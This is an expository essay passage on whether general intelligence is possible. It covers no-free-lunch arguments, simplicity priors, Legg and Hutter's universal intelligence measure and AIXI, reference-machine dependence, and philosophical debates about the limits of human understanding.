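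Lattimore and Hutter point out that if all rules were equally likely, then after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. They propose giving more probability to rules with shorter programs, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. (Legg and Hutter's measure of machine intelligence weights environments in a similar way.) They then prove that if problems are drawn with these probabilities and there are enough possible cases, some method does better than chance. They call this result "extremely weak" because it guarantees that the error rate is below one half, but not by how much.

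Their other result, which is more useful, limits the error of a method that always picks the simplest rule consistent with the examples. Suppose the true rule takes K bits to describe, and the method is given m randomly chosen examples, a small share of all the cases. If the cases are simple to describe, the method's error rate on the remaining cases is at most about 2K/m, ignoring some constants. For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples out of ten million cases, the bound is about 2%. The method does not need to know in advance what kind of regularity to look for.

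A learner with a good bias can still fail on a simple problem if the examples it sees are unrepresentative. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen strings of four binary digits, each labelled with its first digit. A learner who sees only the eight strings that begin with 0 will find that all their labels are 0. The simplest explanation is that every label is 0, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. A random selection would very likely have revealed that the label is the first digit.

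No computer can run this method exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Compression software provides a rough substitute.

Wolpert objects that the argument merely assumes a particular prior and then finds that some methods do better under it. He is right, and Lattimore and Hutter agree that a preference for simplicity is a bias, but they call it a universal one because it does not favour any one style of structure over another. This is only approximately true, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can matter a lot when the strings are short.

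### Who has to defend their assumptions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert's critics concede too much by trying to prove that the world is ordered. The uniform assumption, which treats every way of labelling new cases as equally likely whatever the learner has seen, needs defending too, because it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. All methods therefore do equally badly under it.

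Wolpert had tried to meet this objection by averaging over all the ways of assigning probabilities to problems, instead of over the problems themselves. He again found that as many of these assignments favour one method as favour the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this makes the same kind of uniform assumption about something more abstract. They also question whether it makes sense to suppose that learning problems in the universe follow some objective distribution.

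They keep a weaker version of the theorem, which involves no averaging. For every method that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly and another such method does well. For example, "repeat B" fails under the rule 001, while "reverse B" gets it right. This is enough to rule out unrestricted generality in a learner that has to predict cases it has not seen. A bigger memory would have raised the limit in LeCun's count, which was about storage, but it makes no difference here because even a learner that remembers everything has to guess about button C.

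Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take a model as well as data. A model here is a set of candidate rules that someone considers reasonable for the task. We could give such a method the rules 000 and 111 for one box and a different pair for the next, without changing the procedure. A mathematician can prove that the method performs well relative to whatever model it receives. Such proofs justify choosing the candidate that fits the data best over the one that fits worst. Wolpert's argument had seemed to rule out any justification for that choice.

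This resembles how people work. Someone who sits down to an unfamiliar card game expects turns, suits and a winner, and would not bring those expectations to a weather forecast. But a person also has to decide which expectations fit the situation, whereas a standard method gets its model from its user. If we count everything a person has experienced as data, and suppose that the brain processes it by some fixed procedure, the weaker theorem applies to the person as a whole. Sterkenburg and Grünwald leave room for doubt that the brain follows a fixed procedure, because everyday reasoning may involve informal elements that no algorithm captures.

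### One preference, many kinds of data

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that a single preference for simple patterns helps with many kinds of problem. A general learner may therefore not need to be a large collection of special-purpose learners, each with a bias suited to one kind of problem.

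They first checked how far real data are from the uniform assumption. They used an ordinary compression program to reduce a large set of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the software needed to unpack it. After they randomly shuffled the data, it compressed to only 836.7 megabytes. Shuffling changes only the order of the data, so the difference reflects patterns in that order. They calculated that the probability of uniformly random data compressing as well as the original is less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

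Few people believed that product reviews were random, so Goldblum and colleagues' experiments with neural networks are more informative. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel for each feature, and trained a small convolutional network to classify the rows. Convolutional networks are neural networks designed for images, and their structure reflects the fact that nearby pixels tend to belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Neighbouring pixels in these images had no particular connection, so that structure didn't help.

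The network still performed well. Goldblum and colleagues also measured how far they could compress the trained network, and used the result to calculate an upper limit on its error rate for new rows. This limit was close to the error rate they observed. They conclude that a preference for simple solutions explains almost all of the network's success on these tables.

They found the same preference in language models. They generated number sequences from formulas that use addition, multiplication and integer division, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest such formula that produces it. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to more complex sequences. Its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did.

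GPT-3 could have learned its preference for simple strings from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues tested untrained copies of an older model, GPT-2, with random weights. When these networks produced strings of ten binary digits, repetitive strings came out exponentially more often than irregular ones. The researchers also compared 100,000 strings of 100 digits from the untrained networks with the same number from a uniform random process, and the networks' strings were again simpler. So at least part of the preference comes from the network's design.

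In practice an expert usually chooses a suitable learning method for each problem, and one might suspect that the generality really lies in the expert. Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program could make this choice as well. Suppose it tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back cases and picks the best. With a probability of more than 99%, the chosen model's error rate on new cases from the same source will be less than 3.4 percentage points above its error rate in the test. (Their formula, √((ln 10⁸ + ln 100)/(2 × 20,000)), in fact gives 2.4 points.)

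This does not contradict Wolpert. If the labels were random, practically all 100 million models would be wrong about half the time in the test, and those results would correctly indicate that the models would do no better afterwards. The calculation guarantees only that the test is reliable. Whether any of the models is good depends on whether the data contain a pattern that one of them can find.

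Somebody thought each dataset in these experiments worth collecting, usually because they expected to find a pattern in it. The datasets are therefore a reasonable sample of the problems people give to machines, but a poor sample of the regularities in nature, let alone of all possible problems. The experiments show that one bias can serve very different human purposes, which is relevant to human-range generality but provides little evidence about anything wider.

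What counts as simple also depends on the learner. Goldblum and colleagues note that standard transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, perform a limited amount of computation on each input. This prevents them from carrying out many algorithms that a programmer could write in a few lines. People may also be unable to carry out some rules that have very short programs.

Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, but the theorem does not limit how many useful tasks a single bias can serve. If human learning follows a fixed procedure, it must fail on some problems that another learner could solve. The theorem does not establish how many of those problems follow simple rules, or whether anyone would ever need to solve them.

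## Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence over all computable environments

Giving simple problems more weight than complex ones also makes it possible to score a learner over an unlimited range of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known score of this kind. Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Hutter now works there too. For the paper, they examined more than 70 existing definitions of intelligence and distilled them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to consensus. Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula in which the "wide range" is every computable environment.

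### The formula

On each turn, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. An agent that keeps track of the results can change its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

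The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a Turing machine can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
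- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that this definition emphasizes ability over adaptability. But the agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn in order to score well across many of them. Because reward counts from the first step, an agent that learns faster scores higher.

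### A specialist and an all-rounder

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 5 bits. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) The last two columns give the expected reward for each of two agents.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Alternate between left and right | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.4 |
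| Win a board game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0.2 |

The specialist scores 1/32 × 1 = 0.031. The all-rounder scores 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 0.4 + 1/32 × 0.2 = 0.306, nearly ten times as much. With equal weights they would tie, since each earns a total reward of 1.

Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low for the same reason. Chess has a fairly long description, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. They rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

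However, the score doesn't strictly measure breadth. An agent that earned the full reward for pressing the button and nothing in the other two environments would score 0.5 and beat the all-rounder. In the full measure, the weights add up to at most 1, so a finite number of the simplest environments carry nearly all the weight, and an agent that mastered those could fail everywhere else and still score well. But there could be as many as a billion environments of 30 bits or less, and it is hard to see how an agent could master so many without some general ability to learn.

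### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would add up to zero or infinity. They note that their unequal weights keep the no-free-lunch theorem from applying to their measure.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 next. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that we already treat a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

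Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that an agent cannot learn which environments to expect from experience alone, without a bias at the start. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature follows a fixed rule that assigns one of 19 answers to each of 19 inputs. Each day, all the creatures receive the same input, and only those whose answer equals the input survive. After three days, all the survivors have been right three times. But if the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 survivors will get a new input right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection produces creatures that cope with new inputs only if simple rules, such as "repeat the input", were more common to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was true of life on Earth,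 because molecules form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi). It chooses each action as follows:

1. Like Solomonoff induction, it considers every program that could be producing its environment and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. It discards the programs that contradict what it has observed. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes this elimination as the way AIXI learns.
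3. For each available action, it works out all the ways the future could unfold under the remaining programs, assuming that it keeps choosing well.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

If AIXI had only our three environments to consider, it would start with probabilities of 64% for the button, 32% for the alternating task and 4% for the board game, in proportion to their weights. Once it observed a board, it would rule out the other two environments and choose moves to win.

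No computer can run AIXI. It would have to determine which programs run forever without producing the right output, and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always do this. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no algorithm can even make a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that is certain to settle on the right one eventually. Such an algorithm does exist for a version of AIXI that only has to come within a small margin of the best expected reward.

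Even AIXI would not be competent at everything. One computable environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so no agent can score a perfect 1. In other environments, the sensible choice is the wrong one. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it otherwise. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will have learned to say yes, not knowing that the man will shoot anyone who does so this time. A player who had not noticed the pattern might survive. The highest score therefore goes to the agent that makes the best choices on average, given what it could know, even if it fails in some environments.

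Physical systems cannot match AIXI's score, but mathematically they can come as close as we like. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, another paper from 2015, Leike and Hutter give early rewards more weight than distant ones, so an agent could get almost the same score by looking up AIXI's first moves in a table and acting arbitrarily after that. With four possible observations at each step, a table for 140 steps would need more than 10⁸³ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no general procedure could compute them. Legg and Hutter would still count an agent with such a table as highly intelligent, because they judge an agent only by how well it performs.

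Legg and Hutter did not estimate a person's score. They thought people would do well in very simple environments, but wondered whether some machine-learning algorithms might score as high as people overall, since much of the human brain is devoted to processing signals from the senses.

A high score also does not guarantee good performance on any particular task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would know nothing about roads at first. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add that AIXI is a learning algorithm. The fair comparison is therefore either between AIXI and the procedure that trains a language model, or between an AIXI that has seen the same data and the trained model.

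Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs to serve as environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test used such a measure for letter puzzles. In one puzzle, rated at a complexity of 12, the test-taker must find the letter that follows a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the sequence a, c, e, g alternates with a, z, y, x. People have taken the C-Test, but it only requires them to find patterns, without acting on an environment. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) notes that the general definition still lacks a concrete, computable set of tasks and an explicit notion of difficulty.

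### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a fixed universal Turing machine (one that can run any program), which they call the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes each environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit of change doubles or halves the environment's weight in the measure.

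Suppose another reference machine has the board game built in, so that the game takes 1 bit to describe and the button takes 5. No complexity has changed by more than four bits, but the specialist now scores 0.5 and the all-rounder scores 0.4/32 + 0.4/4 + 0.2/2 = 0.2125.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter later showed that the effect can be large if we allow any universal machine. They describe an environment in which one first action earns the full reward forever and the other earns nothing. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent that happens to start with the right action then scores at least 0.999, even if everything it does afterwards is foolish, while an ordinary AIXI that starts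 with the wrong one scores at most 0.001.

AIXI's expectations also depend on a reference machine, and a bad choice of machine can ruin its behaviour. For any computable behaviour, Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which AIXI considers it very likely that any departure from that behaviour will end all reward forever. AIXI therefore never departs from it, and never learns that the reward would have continued. If the behaviour is a way of predicting binary digits that is right only a third of the time, AIXI keeps using it, although tossing a coin would be right half the time. By one measure, this "dogmatic" machine can be close to the original. Programs written for the original need only ten extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, if AIXI is to conform whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

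Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like. They also prove that if two agents' results ever differ, each beats the other in some environment, so we can choose a machine that favours either one. On some reference machines, a person does not count as more intelligent than Deep Blue.

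This defeats the claim that the measure is objective, which Legg and Hutter listed among its advantages. Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI is only a relative theory. The definition still works, because every agent has a definite score once we choose a machine. An inflation rate similarly depends on which goods economists put in the basket. A strange enough basket would make almost any country's prices look stable, which is a reason to choose the basket carefully and say what is in it.

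But the choice of reference machine is harder to justify. The dogmatic machine looks contrived, and we would like to exclude it by requiring a "natural" machine, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". We could require that the machine be easy to translate to and from a standard one, but then we would have to choose the standard.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest replacing absolute simplicity with a relative measure, under which something is simple if it has a short description for someone who can already use all the information available to them. The text of *Hamlet* is simple for a computer with internet access, because a short command can download it. They prove that another method can predict much better than theirs only if its code already contains extra information about the data. This is a good answer for prediction, where even a poor choice of machine causes only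 a limited number of extra errors in predicting a computable sequence. It does not solve the problem for agents, because an agent that wrongly avoids an option never gets the data that would correct its mistake.

### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

The choice of reference machine determines how much each environment counts. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar makes such a weighting part of the definition of AGI. He calls an agent an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The agent must meet nine conditions, including breadth, quick adaptation, transfer of skills from one task to another, and robustness to small changes in the tasks. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined unless they specify the distribution of tasks, and that no procedure can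 certify in general that an agent is an AGI.

Several of his theorems prove less than he concludes from them. Suppose the breadth condition allows an agent to fail tasks whose probabilities add up to 5%.

Majumdar shows that an agent can qualify under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The two distributions in the comparison contain a single task each, one that the agent does well and one that it does badly, so the result does not show that whether an agent qualifies would differ between two broad and sensible collections of tasks.

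He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can disqualify an agent. But in his proof he adds a task the agent cannot do, and this task must make up more than 5% of the new mixture. An agent that failed 1% of the original tasks would still qualify after any shift of up to four percentage points. Only an agent already near the limit would be as fragile as he says. His theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. He concludes that an agent is not robust if rewording the tasks makes it do worse on 1% of them, but this follows only if the standard allows no exceptions.

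Another theorem concerns transfer. If an agent has taken in I nats (natural units) of information from n practice tasks, the average gap between its scores on those tasks and on new ones is at most √(2I/n), which is 0.1 when I = 50 and n = 10,000. The bound is correct, but it limits how misleading the practice scores can be, not how far skills can transfer. Majumdar infers that practice results are unreliable when I is small, which is backwards, because a smaller I lowers the bound on the gap.

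He argues that no agent is an AGI under every distribution by proving that an agent's average score under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its worst task. This result is correct, but it doesn't rule out an agent that passes every task and so qualifies under every distribution. He also needs a reason to think that every agent fails some task. For a large enough set of tasks, LeCun's count or the no-free-lunch theorem provides that reason.

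The first of Majumdar's two arguments against certification is that an evaluator who sees only a finite sample of tasks can do no better than chance in the worst case. His proof does not support the inequality he derives. An agent that fails 10% of tasks would fail about 100 in a sample of 1,000, and the evaluator would notice. A sample of that size could not distinguish a failure rate of 4.99% from one of 5.01%, but this is true of any test with a pass mark.

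Majumdar's second argument uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that can examine any other program and always decide whether its behaviour has a given property. The theorem covers programs that may run forever. His agents have a limited budget and must stop, so if the list of tasks is finite, an evaluator could run the agent on all of them. Without the budget the theorem would apply, but it would only rule out a certifier that is right about every possible agent, so someone could still prove that a particular agent qualifies.

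Majumdar is right that a claim of generality needs a set of tasks and some idea of how much each one counts. He infers that predictions of when AGI will arrive have no formal meaning unless they specify both. In practice, a rough specification often suffices. Someone who predicts that by 2030 a machine will do most of the work now done in offices has not given an exact distribution over tasks, but we could still tell in 2030 whether the prediction was badly wrong.

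### Degrees of intelligence without an attainable maximum

Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible", because no finite system can be strongly capable in every computable environment. They argue that if a system divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each would shrink to zero. This assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but a single way of learning can serve many tasks. More importantly, the definition gives every agent a score without requiring any agent to reach the maximum, so one agent can score higher than another even though neither can equal AIXI.

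Speed works this way too. Nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, but a jet is still faster than a bicycle. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people usually measure it relative to the ground without proving that the ground is the only correct choice.

Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, with AIXI as an endpoint that real systems can only approach from below. They do not use the score literally, and they define AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. For anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad, they suggest concentrating on tasks of current and future human interest. This could mean excluding all other tasks, which would invalidate many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees, or giving them less weight. Human-range and unrestricted generality could then both be matters of degree, measured by the same kind of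 sum with different weights.

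## Whether a human mind could understand anything

People must score below AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure, but that might only mean they are slow and forgetful. Philosophers have asked whether there are things people could never understand, however much time and help they had.

### A maze that follows the prime numbers

Rats can learn complicated mazes for a reward, but the linguist Noam Chomsky holds that they could never learn one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered branch and left at all the others. *Cognitive Capacity*, an essay about an interview with him, describes a version with 97 branches, where the right turns come at branches 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and so on. A rat that always turned left would choose correctly at 72 of the branches, and a rat with an extraordinary memory could learn every turn by heart, but neither would know that in a longer maze the next right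 turn would come at branch 101. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, attributes the failure to a missing concept, which no amount of training can supply.

Chomsky thinks that people must have limits of the same kind, and calls this a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Similarly, he argues, whatever makes some ideas easy for us to form must exclude others. He distinguishes "problems", which people are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which they are not. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. The prime-number maze is a mystery to rats, and people cannot navigate as ants and bees do, except sometimes with instruments. A mind built differently from ours might find our mysteries easy to solve.

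Chomsky cites no experiment on the maze, though it would be surprising if a rat succeeded. Inferring human limits from the rat's is harder. Someone who had never heard of prime numbers would also fail in the maze, but a teacher could explain them in a few minutes, which nobody can do for a rat. People also seem to differ from other animals in more than one or two special abilities. Cantlon (2024), reviewing comparisons with other primates, finds human advantages across many areas of thought, including basic memory for objects. A broad advantage can still have limits, but it makes the rat a less reliable guide to human limits.

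### Closed to one mind and open to another

The philosopher Colin McGinn turned Chomsky's idea into a definition in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. The property may be ordinary, and another type of mind may grasp it easily. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume thought all human minds do. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom. It might still notice that water freezes and wood burns, and remain puzzled forever, because a mind can recognize a problem it cannot solve.

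McGinn believes people are in this position with consciousness. Some property of the brain must explain why its activity comes with experience, but he sees no way for us to form a concept of that property. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Looking at the brain shows us only objects and processes in space, and he thinks no spatial property could explain an experience. He argues that inference doesn't help either, because we need only physical concepts to explain physical observations. A much bigger brain would have the same trouble if it formed its concepts in the same ways.

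The philosopher Jerry Fodor reviewed McGinn in the London Review of Books, in a piece titled *Too hard for our kind of mind*. He wrote that people are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way". Fodor suggested that these may be the same thing, but McGinn considers them different.

McGinn's claim about inference is the weakest part of his case, because scientists have often arrived at concepts that seemed out of reach. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that our ideas of matter depend so heavily on perception that matter's true nature would always escape us. McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong.

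Fodor had a more general argument, which does not single out any problem. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. A built-in structure limits the ideas that a mind can form.
3. A mind with such limits cannot represent some aspects of the world.
4. Therefore people cannot represent some aspects of the world.

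Vlerick accepts that biology limits our ideas but argues that these limits do not prove that any part of the world is beyond our understanding. Two minds can represent the same thing in different ways. Someone who navigates by street names and someone who navigates by compass bearings have different ideas of a city, yet they may be able to find all the same addresses. Vlerick does not claim that people can understand everything.

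### Deutsch's universal explainers

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no such aid could help, he argues, Rees must be saying that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers an appeal to the supernatural.

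This does not answer McGinn, who thinks that consciousness has an explanation as natural as any other, but one that needs concepts people cannot form. The prime-number maze is not supernatural either, yet no rat can grasp its simple explanation. Deutsch must therefore also claim that a mind able to create explanations at all can create every possible one. Otherwise there could be minds that understand explanations we cannot, just as we understand the maze and rats do not.

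Computers do have a threshold of this kind. With a few basic operations and enough memory, a machine can imitate every other computer. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic essay, uses this to defend Deutsch's view. It argues that a program can imitate anything a physical object does, so the only limits on a mind are memory and speed, and we can always add more of both. But a universal machine only runs the programs that someone gives it. Nobody has proved a similar result about coming up with explanations, and it is hard to see how anyone could without an exact definition of an explanation. Deutsch is more cautious about a related claim, that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He calls it a guess and admits that there could be levels in between.

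Chomsky replies to Deutsch that an endless supply of better explanations need not include all of them, just as English is infinite but does not include Greek. This logical point is correct, but English speakers can report what practically any Greek sentence means, and Vlerick says Chomsky overlooks this possibility.

### The pencil-and-paper argument

Hassabis appealed to the same fact about computers when, in the reply to LeCun that The Decoder quotes, he called brains approximate Turing machines. Applied to a person, the argument might go like this:

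1. A person with a pencil, enough paper and enough patience can carry out any step-by-step procedure.
2. Anything computable has a step-by-step procedure that computes it.
3. So a person can compute anything computable.
4. So human intelligence is general.

The argument is well supported for computing, because Turing designed his machines to imitate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that in the 1930s a "computer" was a human clerk who calculated by rote. Turing said that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine", as quoted on the website Quotewise. But a procedure in this sense by definition requires no insight or ingenuity from the person who follows it, so the ability to follow one is a poor sign of general intelligence.

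Even a rat might pass such a test. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin published a universal Turing machine with only 22 instructions, each specifying what to do when the machine reads a certain symbol in a certain state. Suppose a trainer taught a rat these 22 responses, used coloured lights to show the current state and supplied as much tape as the rat needed. If the tape started with the right symbols, the rat could compute anything computable, including which branches of Chomsky's maze have prime numbers. We would hardly say that the rat understood prime numbers, because the understanding would belong to whoever prepared the tape.

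Following a procedure is also much easier than discovering it. A clerk following a complete description of Deep Blue could in principle have beaten Kasparov without knowing that its symbols stood for chess pieces, though a single move might have taken more than a thousand years.

Some procedures take too long even for machines. The encyclopedia gives the example of testing whether a logical formula is true whatever its variables stand for. We write a row for every combination of true and false and check the formula in each, so every extra variable doubles the number of rows. At one row per second, 59 variables would take longer than the universe has existed. A computer a billion times as fast could have reached only 88 variables in that time. Yet anyone can see at a glance that "if these hundred statements are all true, then the first is true" always holds. A person who understands a problem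 may find a shortcut that they would miss by only following the general procedure.

### From computing to learning

Hassabis spoke of learning anything computable, which takes more than being able to compute it. Taken literally, his claim is false, because the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

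*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that every computable prediction method fails to learn some computable sequence. The method receives binary digits one at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. It learns the pattern if its probability for the correct digit approaches 1. To construct a sequence it can't learn, we calculate its prediction at every step and choose a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Its probability for the correct digit then never rises above one half. The sequence is computable because we can compute each prediction and use it to choose the next digit.

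Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky used to predict coin flips, shows how this works. At the start, the rule gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities, so we can choose 0. It now gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so we choose 1. The probabilities are equal again and we choose 0, after which the rule gives 0 a probability of 3/5 and we choose 1. Continuing in this way defeats Laplace's rule with the sequence 010101…, which a child could continue. Defeating a better method would require a more complicated sequence, but one always exists.

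The learner in the three-button example failed because it had not seen what button C did, but here the learner can watch the sequence forever and still fail. The only reason the proof does not apply to Solomonoff induction is that no computer can run it. So if the brain works like a Turing machine, as Hassabis suggests, there must be computable patterns it would never learn by watching.

This rules out unrestricted generality even for a learner with unlimited resources, but it matters much less for human-range generality. To construct such a sequence for a particular brain, we would need a complete description of how that brain makes predictions, and we have no reason to expect such a sequence to occur in nature. In an interview, while discussing what a Turing machine can model, Hassabis says that most natural things have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time (Hassabis and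 Manyika, 2026). A learner suited to such structures could learn a great deal without being able to learn everything computable.

Hassabis might also have meant that someone could teach a person any computable pattern. This claim is easier to defend, because the teacher can explain the program. But the teacher, or someone before the teacher, had to discover the program first.

### A person, a culture or a person with tools

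Goldfeder and colleagues replied to Hassabis that limits on memory, time and attention are what matter. But people have extended all three for thousands of years. Writing adds to memory, machines save time, and other people can attend to what one person has to ignore. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, distinguish what a "bare" brain can understand from what a "scaffolded" one can. Nobody could model the Earth's climate in their head, but scientists do it with mathematics and computers. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists understand it collectively. Because people can keep combining and improving such aids, Boudry and colleagues think it unlikely that science will ever reach a point where it can go no further, though they accept that it may slow down as each advance becomes more expensive.

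These aids extend the limits without removing them, as the computer did when it raised the number of variables from 58 to 88. A deadline can also make a limit permanent. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may need to solve a problem to preserve the conditions that let them solve problems at all, and if they take too long, they may never solve it.

Our tools may also share our limits. Wolpert (2022) considers language perhaps the most important aid to human thought, but calls it "horribly limited". He asks whether mathematics, which people ultimately formulate in language, is deeply limited too. X-ray film helps us because it turns something invisible into a picture. If some part of the world could not be translated into anything a person could read, more equipment of this kind would not help. Wolpert raises this possibility but does not show that any such part exists.

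Once tools count, we have to ask whether the person is general or only the person and tools together. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch argues that if Einstein needed a pencil to understand something, the understanding belonged to Einstein and the pencil together, but adds that the important results went back into Einstein's brain, where he could reason further with them. Whether a person can reason further with the results seems a useful test of whether that person has learned something. A player could beat Carlsen by copying a chess program's moves without learning chess, but would have learned something if they studied the program's games and then played better without it.

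A culture can discover far more than any of its members. Many physicists developed quantum theory over several decades, and the ability to discover it arguably belonged to the group. But a culture is useful only to someone who can learn from it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes learned to say at most a few words. A physics student can learn in a few years what took generations to discover, and that ability belongs largely to the student.

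Human-range generality depends mainly on what a person can do or learn. When we compare a person with a machine, both should have the same kind of help. If we count what a person can do with a library, a computer and a thousand colleagues, we should give the machine equivalent resources.

### Why it is hard to give an example

Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand". Boudry and colleagues distinguish having an accurate theory of something from being able to grasp it intuitively, as Vlerick and Boudry had done in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Each corner has four coordinates, each 0 or 1, so a tesseract has 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. The calculation is easy, but probably nobody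 can picture a tesseract as clearly as a cube.

If understanding requires an intuitive grasp, there are already things people cannot understand. Physicists predict quantum phenomena with great accuracy and still find them baffling. Chomsky sees gravity as a similar case. Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on a distant one with nothing in between. According to Chomsky, later scientists never made this conceivable, but lowered their goal from understanding the world to having theories they could understand. If an accurate theory is enough, however, gravity is one of the great successes of human understanding, and the example supports Deutsch.

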